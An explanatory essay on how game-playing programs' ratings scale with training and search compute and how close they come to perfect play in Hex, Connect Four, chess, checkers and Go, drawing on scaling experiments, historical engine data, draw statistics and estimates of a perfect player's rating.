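The formula describes a player who is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given error. The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are errors, the formula gives an error rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine out of ten are errors, the rates are 38% and 8%. By this formula, tournament players err more often when nine out of ten moves are errors than amateurs do when half are.

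The data also show that players rated 2700, among the best in the world, err more often in positions where 90% of the moves are errors than players rated 1200 do in positions where 30% are. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential (the share of moves that are errors) by 0.2 affects the error rate more than the 600-point difference in rating.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which decisions would be errors. Half the decisions in their sample were errors, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

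| Information used | Correct predictions, different positions |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| All three | 75% |

Adding rating and time to difficulty did not measurably improve the program's predictions. They did help when Anderson and colleagues compared players facing exactly the same position. Predictions were then 62% correct using the player's rating alone, 54% using time alone, and 63% using both.

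Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. But the figures mean that positions differ more in difficulty than these players differ in skill, so an error rate means little unless we know which positions it was measured on.

Thinking time is the closest human counterpart to search compute. In the three-minute games that Anderson and colleagues studied, the error rate rose sharply in the last few seconds, but when a player had more than about ten seconds left, the exact amount hardly mattered. Extra time reduced errors proportionally more for stronger players, much as search helped Leela's strong network more than its weak one. Players who spent longer on a move erred more often, even in the same position, probably because they took longer when they didn't know what to do.

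In a few common positions, stronger players made more errors than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues looked for a tactical reason, such as deliberately giving up the theoretical result to set a trap. They found none, because the player to move had a forced win in each position and could do no worse than draw. They don't know why the stronger players made more errors.

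## Experiments that vary compute and the size of the game together

Most tests against exact answers measure how far one or two finished programs fall short of perfect play. They don't measure how fast the gap would shrink with more training, or how much more training a larger game would need. To measure both, Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on seven board sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9.

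The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the programs at intervals during training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in total. The strongest copies also played MoHex, the perfect Hex program that is rated zero on Jones's scale. All the trained programs searched 64 positions per move, both in training and in these matches.

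For each amount of training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), Jones took the best rating that any program had reached. On every board the curve has the same shape. The rating stays near that of a random player at first, then climbs in a nearly straight line as log C increases, and finally flattens at zero. On an n×n board, the climb follows

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400

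Ten times as much compute adds 510 points, and one more row and column subtracts 430. Training compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 10^(430/510), or about seven, to offset each added row and column.

On the 9×9 board, the line reaches zero, or perfect play, at about 10^16.2 FLOP. Training a program to within 50 Elo points of that level took a little under three hours on one graphics card. The formula predicts that a program with half the compute needed for perfect play will score 29% against a perfect opponent, and one with a tenth will score 5%. The real curves level off more gradually near perfect play than the formula predicts.

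Rising above random play takes much less compute than reaching perfect play, and the amount needed grows more slowly with board size. Jones reports that it quadruples with each step up in board size, although the fitted parameters imply that it only about doubles. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in the ratings, which might have meant that a program had discovered a key idea, but the ratings rose smoothly.

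### The two-thirds rule

Jones summarizes the slope with the rule of thumb that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. Paul Christiano pointed out a toy model that gives the same win rate, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the player with the highest number wins.

Suppose one player draws n numbers and the other m. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). With n = 2m, that is 2/3. Setting this probability equal to the Elo formula gives the rating difference D:

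n / (n + m) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so D = 400 × log10(n/m)

In the model, every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds exactly 400 points. Liu, Mang and colleagues (*When Agents Slow Down*, 2026) prove this for any process that keeps the best of its independent attempts, whatever the distribution of scores, provided ties have zero probability.

The slope in Hex is steeper. Doubling the compute adds 510 × log10(2), or 154 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 71%. Multiplying it by 1.7 is enough to win two thirds of the games. Jones treats the resemblance to the toy model as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

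The toy model also has no ceiling, because a higher number is always possible. We can add one by supposing that each draw has a small probability p of being a perfect strategy. A player who has drawn a perfect strategy scores one half against a perfect opponent when the players swap sides, and any other player scores zero.

| Number of draws | 0.01/p | 0.1/p | 1/p | 3/p | 10/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
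| Rating relative to perfect play | −920 | −521 | −134 | −17 | 0 |

The rating climbs by 400 points per tenfold increase and then levels off over roughly the last factor of ten, much like the Hex curves. Many other mechanisms would produce a similar curve, so the similarity doesn't show that Hex programs hold a pool of strategies and pick the best one.

A curve can also level off well below the optimum. Liu and colleagues gave four AI agents based on language models 14 open-ended programming and research problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session, and compared their progress with the 400-point line. Several agents started above the line, meaning that they gained more from continuing a session than from starting afresh. When the problems were pooled, all four had fallen below it at the largest budgets. On one programming contest problem, agents levelled off during runs of several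 days with plenty of room left to improve, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. We know that the Hex programs level off at perfect play only because MoHex provides an independent standard.

### Other games, other slopes

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces on a 6×6 board and end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained networks with between 4 and 256 neurons per layer, repeated each run six times, and rated the programs by playing them against each other. They also compared the programs with a perfect solver in Connect Four and a nearly perfect player in Pentago.

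Ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and flattened near optimal play, but the slope was less than half that in Hex. The table gives the slopes for these games and for three others that the following paragraphs introduce. I calculated the last column from the slopes.

| Game | Rating points per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
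|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | 510 | 71% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 148 | 56% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% |

In Connect Four and Pentago, a program needs about 3.5 times its opponent's compute to score two thirds, so the two-thirds rule doesn't hold for all games. The slope also depends on more than the game. Jones made the networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider and chose not to tune the training settings. Neumann and Gros don't know why their slopes are so much lower than the one in Hex.

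They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more practice games. Playing strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives their odds of winning. In Connect Four, it grows as the 0.88 power of the number of parameters when training is unlimited, and as the 0.55 power of compute when the network is the best size for the compute available. The best number of parameters therefore grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large, which leaves enough compute to train on about 2.4 times as many practice positions. By this rule, AlphaZero's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them, though nobody knows whether a rule from Connect Four and Pentago applies to chess or Go.

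A straight line in rating means that playing strength grows as a power of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that strength may be unbounded in games whose optimal strategy is unknown. But strength has a limit in any game that always ends, because nobody can expect more than half the points against a perfect opponent if the players swap sides. In chess, that limit may still be too far away to matter in practice.

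Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the method to single-player video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and Craftax, in which the player explores, gathers resources and fights. They turned scores into ratings by having every pair of programs play the same 1,024 levels separately and counting the higher score on each level as a win. They then fitted a line to programs trained with 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and used it to forecast larger runs.

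At 10^18 FLOP, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 44 points too low in Craftax. At 10^19 FLOP, it was about 80 points too high in both. At these slopes, 80 points is equivalent to a little more than a doubling of compute, though Zheng and colleagues regard the forecasts as accurate. Two games are too few to tell whether the line is starting to bend.

Ratings were far easier to forecast than average scores. But the rating scale here has no perfect player to anchor it, whereas Hex has MoHex. The largest Craftax program scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, and its rating line did not visibly level off.

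### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, a close relative of awari, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with network size at first. But the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones, even though a larger network can represent anything a smaller one can. In 2022 they suspected that the format in which the program received the board caused the decline. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same decline in checkers and proposed a different explanation, based on how often positions occur in training.

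Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the n-th most common item in a collection is proportional to 1/n^α, with α often close to 1. The law holds approximately for words in a text. It also holds for positions in games played by AlphaZero-style programs, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0 in Connect Four and Pentago.

A simple game tree explains why. If every position has seven moves and players choose at random, the starting position occurs in every game. Each of the seven positions after one ply occurs in a seventh of the games, and each of the 49 positions after two plies occurs in a forty-ninth. The positions after k plies have ranks of around 7^k and frequencies of 1/7^k, so frequency falls roughly as 1/rank. In this tree the frequency falls in steps, which real rules and better play smooth out.

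According to an existing theory of language models, networks learn tasks in order of frequency, and larger networks learn more of the rare ones. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four, where networks estimated the result less accurately as positions became rarer, and larger networks did better overall. Common positions come early in the game, and an exact solver needs far longer to evaluate them than the rare ones that come later. The networks were therefore most accurate on the positions that take longest to solve exactly, which makes them a good complement to search.

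To test whether the frequencies of positions affect the scaling, Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the Connect Four programs chose moves in matches. Less randomness concentrated play on fewer positions and changed how steeply strength rose with network size. The frequencies and the slope changed together even in the range where randomness hardly affected the quality of the moves, which suggests that the frequencies themselves matter. But the slope didn't depend on the frequencies in the simple way that the language-model theory predicts.

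In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up and the number of possible positions keeps growing for most of the game. In Oware and checkers, captures empty the board, and many games therefore end in the same few positions. This makes late positions among the most common, though they matter little because a short search can solve them. The largest Oware network first learned to judge early positions, then got worse at them while it kept improving on late ones. Smaller networks did better on the early positions, which have more influence on who wins.

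Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions are harder to forget because their results hardly change as the program improves. This is still a hypothesis, and it can't be the full explanation, because leaving late positions out of training didn't solve the problem. The decline also depends on the training method. With different settings, Oware programs reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached perfect play.

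Craftax has a smaller reversal. At 10^14 FLOP the larger of two networks did better, at 3 × 10^14 the smaller one did, and at 10^15 the larger one was ahead again. Zheng and colleagues believe that the programs first learned to fight, then learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward, and gave up much of the fighting. Replacing one skill with another takes less capacity than keeping both, and the smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law applies to all environments of this kind.

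### Trading training for search

Jones also varied how many positions the programs searched per move in matches on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. A program that needs 512 positions per move would need about 34 after ten times as much training and two or three after a hundred times as much. At that rate, about 200 times as much training would reduce the search to one position per move.

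Whether training more in order to search less saves compute depends on how much the program will play. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 operations per position was large enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. If the program searches 64 positions per move, each move takes about 3 × 10^7 operations, so the 10^16.2 operations used in training would be enough for about half a billion moves. For a program that plays only a few games, improving its moves by searching more takes far less compute than training more.

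If training adds 510 points per tenfold increase, the exchange rate implies about 430 points for ten times the search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured a similar gain in chess, but only at first. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then rated it against Stockfish with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
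|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase in search added less than a third as many rating points as the increase from 100 to 1,000. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, which is too little to explain the drop. But some of the drop may come from the measurement and not from chess itself, because draws compress ratings at this level and Braun ran the two largest searches partly in parallel, which makes each search less efficient. Either way, search stops replacing training at a constant rate. Jones also found that the benefit of search levels off, so the factor of fifteen holds only over a limited range.

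### How far the Hex formula can be trusted

Setting the rating to zero in Jones's formula gives the training compute for perfect play:

log10(C) = (4400 + 430n) / 510

Jones checked such predictions by fitting the formula to the smaller boards and comparing its predictions with the results on larger ones. The error shrank quickly as the fit included more boards. One could also extrapolate to 19×19, the size of a Go board. Since each cell is empty, black or white, 3^(n²) is a rough upper bound on the number of positions on an n×n board.

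| Board | Training compute, main fit | Training compute, alternative fit | Bound on positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 10^16.2 | 10^16.7 | 10^38.6 |
| 13×13 | 10^19.6 | 10^20.6 | 10^80.6 |
| 19×19 | 10^24.6 | 10^26.5 | 10^172 |

Going from a 9×9 board to a 19×19 board multiplies the training compute predicted by the main fit by 270 million and the upper bound on the number of positions by more than 10^133. Training compute grows exponentially in the board's width n, while the bound on positions grows exponentially in n². If the fit held, training on 19×19 would take about 92,000 years on the single graphics card that took three hours for 9×9, or one year on 92,000 such cards. Large AI companies could easily afford that, but a table of all the positions would be impossible to build at any price.

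Programs can play well with so little compute because a network applies what it learns in one position to others that resemble it. On the 9×9 board, Jones's longest training runs used about two billion positions, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A program also has to handle only the positions that arise in its games, while a proof, as in checkers, must cover every reply the opponent could make.

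Still, a proof takes far less compute than the bound on positions suggests. By September 2010, the solver described in *Solving Hex* (Arneson, Hayward and Henderson, 2010) had settled 53 of the 81 opening moves on the 9×9 board. Researchers now know all the winning openings on boards up to that size and four on the 10×10 board. Nobody has measured the compute needed for both training and proof over a wide enough range of boards to say how quickly the two diverge.

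The figure for 19×19 is unreliable. The alternative fit comes from Jones's check on the ratings, in which every program played a single strong opponent instead of all the others. Its estimate differs from the main fit's by a factor of three at 9×9 and 74 at 19×19. Both fits rest on seven board sizes, the largest with less than half as many rows as a 19×19 board. The networks, search and training method that worked on small boards may also fail on larger ones, as they did for the largest networks in Oware. Even if someone trained a program on 19×19, there is no perfect player to compare it with, so if its rating levelled off, we couldn't tell whether it had reached perfect play or its training had stalled.

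### What "perfect play" means in these studies

Jones calls the best 9×9 programs on par with perfect play because they do about as well as MoHex in matches where the two swap sides. These matches are a weaker test than they appear, because when MoHex moves first, it has a forced win however well the other program plays. When MoHex moves second, it starts from a lost position, where every move counts as perfect, so it can play perfectly without choosing moves that make the win hard to find.

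*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jones's strongest program won 92.2% of its games against MoHex when moving first. A perfect player would have won them all, so in about one game in thirteen the program made at least one error that turned a win into a loss. If it won at the same rate moving first against a perfect player and lost every game moving second, it would score about 46% over an equal number of each. That score alone corresponds to a rating only 27 points below perfect play, a gap that is hard to see on a curve covering nearly 2,000 rating points.

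Overall ratings also count games against imperfect opponents, so they can also rank programs differently than results against the perfect player do. Another of Jones's programs won only 77% of its games as first player against MoHex, yet it had a higher overall rating than two programs that won 92.2%.

Lovering and colleagues then built positions around patterns that Hex players learn, such as two stones that can always connect because the opponent can block only one of two links. They arranged the boards so that the program would lose unless it used the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win. The search found them first, and the network learned them with further training.

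The program used a pattern less often when it didn't need it immediately. In one won position, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. In 25% of the tests for wasted moves, it filled cells that could no longer affect the result. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, and it rated most of the available moves as almost certain to win. The comparison suggests that the program takes longer mainly because its training didn't favor faster wins, not because it can't find them. The tests of KataGo's endgame moves couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

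Neumann and Gros found a more serious weakness in Connect Four. Their largest programs came within 10 rating points of the perfect solver in matches, collecting about 97% of the points that perfect play would have earned. The researchers then tested the networks without search on positions reached by random moves. Larger networks were hardly better than smaller ones at identifying which side was winning, and their move probabilities remained far from the solver's at every size. Part of the gap in move probabilities is harmless, because the solver counts only the fastest win as correct, but that does not explain the errors about which side was winning.

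The programs rarely met such positions in training, and in matches they searched 300 lines of play per move, which would correct some of the networks' mistakes. Neumann and Gros didn't test the full programs on the same positions. Kong and colleagues ran that kind of test on less thoroughly trained Connect Four programs, and many moves still differed from the solver's even with search.

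## What more compute bought in decades of competition

In experiments like the ones with Hex, researchers vary compute and keep nearly everything else the same, but this is practical only for small games. Full-size chess and Go programs have competed for decades on machines from a 1950s mainframe to modern supercomputers, so their results cover a far wider range of compute. However, later programs had better methods as well as faster hardware, which makes the effect of compute harder to isolate.

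### The long record in chess and Go

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and hardware details for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990. For chess, they measured compute in positions searched per second and took ratings from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. For Go, they measured compute in floating-point operations per second and calculated each program's rating from its opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones (extra stones the weaker player gets at the start). They fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of compute.

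| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Rating points per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
| Standard error of that figure | 16 | 24 |
| Share of the variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in points | 180 | 396 |
| Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | 60% | 60% |

I calculated the last row from the slopes. Doubling compute in chess adds 242 × log10(2), or 73 points, which is an expected score of 60% under the Elo formula. A program needs about three times its opponent's compute to score two thirds. The slopes are less than half the slope in Hex, but the comparison is loose because the Hex figure is for training compute and these are mostly for compute used during play.

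The 88% in chess doesn't mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress, because compute and knowledge of how to write chess programs both grew steadily over the period, compute by about 38% a year. Suppose that tenfold compute adds only 120 points, or 17 points a year at that growth rate, and that better methods added another 17 points a year on any hardware. Fitting a line to compute alone would attribute all 34 points a year to compute, or about 242 points per tenfold increase, and the line would fit almost perfectly.

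Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading on other grounds. They point out that engineers in these fields test whether more compute helps before buying it, and that the owners of the machines spent heavily on them. They concede that the argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when developers began to spend less on hardware. In their conclusion, they credit compute together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it, which is a more modest claim than readers might infer from the percentage.

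Positions per second is also an awkward measure of compute because it leaves out how much calculation a program does on each position. In their 2017 match, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, according to Silver and colleagues. With 875 times fewer positions, AlphaZero should have been about 700 points weaker by the trend line for chess programs. Instead it won 64 to 36, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. AlphaZero wasn't short of compute, since it did far more calculation on each position.

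Go programs improved sharply in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, an ancestor of AlphaZero's search, and again when AlphaGo added neural networks. These jumps probably explain much of the wider scatter around the line.

### Old programs on new machines

Running an old program on a new computer can separate the effect of hardware from that of software. The forum user hippke did this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. On a 1994 Pentium, Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415. On a modern server with about 200 times the compute, it drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest, which puts its rating at about 2689, 941 points below Stockfish's. The faster machine therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one.

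This is about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, half the historical slope. The figure is rough because the match has a margin of error of 63 points and the two programs' ratings come from different lists.

Hardware accounted for more of the improvement in a comparison over a shorter period. In hippke's tests, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Desktop processors of the same price became about eight times faster between those years, and that speedup alone was enough for Stockfish 3 to close half of the 379-point gap between the two versions.

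| Comparison | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team's planning estimate | 200 |
| Stockfish 3 with 8 times the compute | 209 |
| Rebel 6 with about 200 times the compute | 120 |

An old program gains less from each doubling of compute partly because the doubling adds less search depth. With alpha-beta pruning alone, an extra ply in chess takes about six times the work, so a doubling adds only 0.39 plies. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that modern programs also search unpromising moves less deeply, which can bring the effective branching factor below two. A doubling then adds more than one ply. Stockfish 13 needed only 20,000 positions per move to play about as well as Rebel 6 did with 16 million.

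The measured contribution of hardware therefore depends on which program runs on it. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 lost about 400 points, dropping from about 3,400 to 3,000, when limited to the compute of an ordinary 1997 computer. A larger change in hardware gained Rebel only 274 points. Even on a 1994 machine, Stockfish 8 would have played at about Garry Kasparov's level, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

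Software has also made large gains on fixed hardware. CCRL, a group that tests chess programs under standard conditions, rates the strongest early version of Stockfish, from 2011, at 3148 and Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, at 3644, both on four processor threads, according to the forum post *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*. That is a gain of 35 points a year from software alone. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, hardware and software together averaged 38 points a year, though over a different period and on a different scale. These figures are hard to reconcile with a reading in which methods contributed only the remaining 12%.

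### Smaller gains from deeper search

Around 1980, Ken Thompson had versions of Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra ply was worth about 200 rating points. If each ply took about six times the compute, that is about 257 points per tenfold increase, close to the historical slope. In a later experiment with Joe Condon, the gains began to shrink beyond seven plies.

Forecasters disagreed about how far the trend would go. Regan recounts that in 1990 the team behind Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, expected a search of 14 or 15 plies to reach a rating of 3400. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had run large experiments, argued that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Both forecasts were wrong, because Deep Blue beat the world champion, but a chart from 1998 puts it at only 2700 to 2750 with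 13 plies, well below the line through its predecessors.

Regan also rated programs by the quality of their moves, as evaluated by Rybka, a strong chess program. By this measure Chess 4.7 played at 2120 in 1978 and Deep Blue at 2850 in 1997, and most later champions were around 3000. Progress seems to flatten, but some of the flattening may come from using Rybka, whose evaluations don't reliably distinguish between players much above 3000.

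In checkers the returns from depth may even have turned negative. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) reprints a 2003 article which reports that Chinook played better with a 19-ply search than with 21 or 23 plies. The article doesn't give the number of games, and a difference between such strong versions could easily be due to chance. More plausibly, the gains levelled off, since with 19 plies and its eight-piece databases Chinook could often determine the result by the fifth move, which left little for a deeper search to find.

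No such databases exist for checking chess programs' moves early in the game. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the point where returns shrink depends on the program as well as the game.

### When nearly every game is a draw

Draws become more common as players improve. For *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Flick, Jensen and colleagues had Stockfish play thousands of games against itself at three reduced strengths. Draws made up 1.1% of games at the weakest setting, 12.8% at the middle one and 16.2% at the strongest. The stronger setting did better in direct matches, but the three settings didn't fit on one consistent Elo scale.

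Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, and that a program holds the draw in a share s of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. Its expected score is s/2, so the Elo formula puts it

D = 400 × log10((2 − s) / s)

points below perfect play.

| Share of games held to a draw | Points below perfect play |
|---|---|
| 2% | 798 |
| 10% | 511 |
| 50% | 191 |
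| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 3.5 |

A program that goes from drawing 90% of its games against a perfect opponent to drawing 99% loses a tenth as many games, but its rating rises by just 31 points. Near perfect play, even a large proportional drop in losses barely raises the rating.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can consult chess programs, is the extreme case. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) already described draw rates of 80% to 90% as a crisis. *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, by the forum user jefk, reports that every game in the 32nd world championship final was a draw unless someone entered a move incorrectly. The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) found that 54% of its games had ended by August 2026, all in draws.

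As with Chinook's winning record, these results don't prove that the players made no outcome-changing errors. Some may have reached lost positions that their opponents, relying on similar programs, didn't notice.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation is testing a scoring system, described in ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, that gives three points to a player who ends a drawn game with more material and one point to the opponent. According to a participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, the federation has also held an event with deliberately unbalanced openings because otherwise all the games would be draws.

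It borrowed the second idea from the Top Chess Engine Championship, or TCEC, a long-running competition between chess programs. Its organizers choose the openings, and each pair of programs plays every opening twice, once from each side. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that the programs in that season's final had almost no freedom to choose their own opening. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the results of selected 100-game finals, which show how much the share of draws has changed.

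| Season | Ended | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 24 | April 2023 | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws fell by more than half while the programs grew stronger, likely because the openings became less balanced. Stockfish also lost more games than before, probably because its opponent played the better side of every opening once.

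If two perfect players play the same opening twice, swapping sides, they will each win once if the opening is winning for one side and draw both games if it isn't. An uneven result over the pair therefore proves that somebody made an error that changed the outcome of a game. This is one reason Stockfish's developers now count pairs. Version 17.1 gained at most 20 rating points over its predecessor but won nearly twice as many pairs as it lost.

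Unbalanced openings make it easier to tell two programs apart, but they make ratings harder to interpret. One program's lead over another now depends on how lopsided the organizers make the openings. Since nobody knows the true value of most of these openings, a win for the side the opening favors may be the correct result or may be due to a mistake by the loser.

### Perfect endings that don't raise the rating

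In February 2026, Jouni Uski posted the results of a 50,000-game match in reply to Ajedrecista's post about the new eight-piece tables. Stockfish played against a copy of itself that could look up every position with up to six pieces. Each side had one processor thread and ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. Judging by the name of the opening file, White began each game with an advantage of about one pawn.

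The version without tables won 13,671 games, lost 13,853 and drew 22,476, which puts it 1.26 Elo points behind, with a margin of error of 1.46. The tables may therefore have added anywhere from nothing to about three points. hippke had guessed that seven-piece tables were worth about 50.

Perfect play in trillions of positions made no measurable difference to the rating. Stockfish probably plays most of these endings correctly without help, and according to another participant in the discussion, its network learned partly from tablebase data. In many games the result is also already clear when six pieces are left. These games were very fast, and slower ones might give a different figure, though more thinking time should help the version without tables find the right moves.

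The match also shows that ratings give little information about particular kinds of error. Someone who knew only the two ratings could not tell which version could not make a mistake in a six-piece ending.

### Guesses at a perfect player's rating

Match results show which of two players is stronger and roughly by how much, but they can't show how far either is from perfect play, because ratings measure only the differences between players. To place a perfect player on the rating scale, someone has to guess how a known player would score against it.

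Regan has made several such guesses. The blog post *Chess Knightmare and Turings Dream* (2012) supposes that Viswanathan Anand, then the world champion, could draw two games in a hundred against any perfect player. That result implies a gap of 798 rating points. Anand was rated about 2800, so perfect play would be rated around 3600.

Regan's next estimate, in *Truth From Zero?* (2017), starts from a program instead. It assumes that the best programs of the time, if they varied their moves slightly at random, would score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. Their TCEC ratings were about 3226, so no player could be rated above 3530 to 3610. Regan equates this score with two or three draws in twenty games, but a draw is worth half a point, so it would take four to six. With only two or three draws, the limit would rise to between 3660 and 3740.

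By 2025 the assumed score had gone up. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from a course Regan teaches, call it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against anyone, which would put a perfect player at most about 200 points ahead, in the 3800s or below. The notes give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

The rating of perfect play can also be estimated from the moves themselves. Average error falls as ratings rise, so a line through the data can be extended to the point where the error reaches zero. For games from the second half of 2024, that point is a rating of 3193, which the best programs have already passed. A different measure is how often players choose the move ranked first by the program used to judge the games, and extending it to 100% gives a rating of more than 5000. That program itself played at only about 3100 to 3200, and according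 to the notes, any estimate above that level from these data should not be relied on.

Whether programs have overtaken the estimate of 3600 depends on the scale. CCRL rates Stockfish 17.1 higher, at 3644. But *Truth From Zero?* considers TCEC's ratings closer to the human scale, and in 2017 they were roughly 200 points lower than CCRL's for the same leading programs. If that difference still holds, Stockfish 17.1 would be at about 3450 on TCEC's scale, below the estimate. The limit in the 3800s seems to assume the higher scale, so part of the increase since 2017 may come from changing scales.

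Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling for chess Elo ratings at 4000, arguing that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always steer the game into a draw. This is a good argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling would be 4000 rather than 3700 or 4300.

Perfect play may not have a single rating. Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, pointed out that a player who never makes an outcome-changing error may have many moves to choose from. In a drawn position, one such player might trade off all the pieces and draw with a weak opponent, while another sets problems until the opponent makes a losing mistake. Both play perfectly, but the second would have a much higher rating. Regan's limits apply to the most dangerous opponent possible, and other perfect players could be rated well below them.

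All of these limits depend on an assumed score against an opponent that nobody has ever played. More compute can only partly test that assumption. A future program that beat today's Stockfish in 95% of games would refute the 25% figure. But if no program ever did, Stockfish might be close to perfect, or its rivals might share its weaknesses.

Another reader made a similar point about AlphaZero, whose rating levelled off in training not far above Stockfish's. The reader asked whether the same method, run fifteen years earlier, would have levelled off just above the best program of that time. If so, we could infer little from the plateau about how close AlphaZero was to perfect play.

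### Go and the meaning of a handicap

Ratings can rise much further above the best humans in Go than in chess. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 was more than 1,500 points above the best human players, according to *Truth From Zero?*, while AlphaZero's lead over them in chess was less than 700. Silver and colleagues' matches show how much of this difference comes from draws.

| AlphaZero's match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating lead |
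|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 402 |
| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

AlphaZero lost eight games in shogi (Japanese chess) and none in chess, yet its rating lead was four times as large in shogi.

The formula for the distance to perfect play works in Go too. With a komi that rules out draws, one side has a won position from the start. If a program keeps the win in a share s of its games on that side, it again scores s/2 against a perfect player. But s is harder to raise in Go. A chess player can make several slightly inferior moves and still hold a draw, while in an even game of Go, losing a single point may lose the game. Regan expects a higher ceiling in Go for this reason, and because each player makes more than a hundred moves.

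A lead of 1,500 points is also impossible to check directly, since the weaker player would win only about one game in 5,600. Ratings this far apart depend on chains of intermediate opponents and on the assumption that rating differences add up along the chain.

Handicap stones also measure the gap between unequal players, by how many the weaker player needs for an even game. Go professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them about three stones. Programs could prove this guess too low by regularly beating professionals who start with four, but they could never prove it right, because a program that loses when giving four stones may just be weaker than a perfect player. Even on the much smaller 9×9 board, KataGo's assessments of openings were still changing in February 2026.

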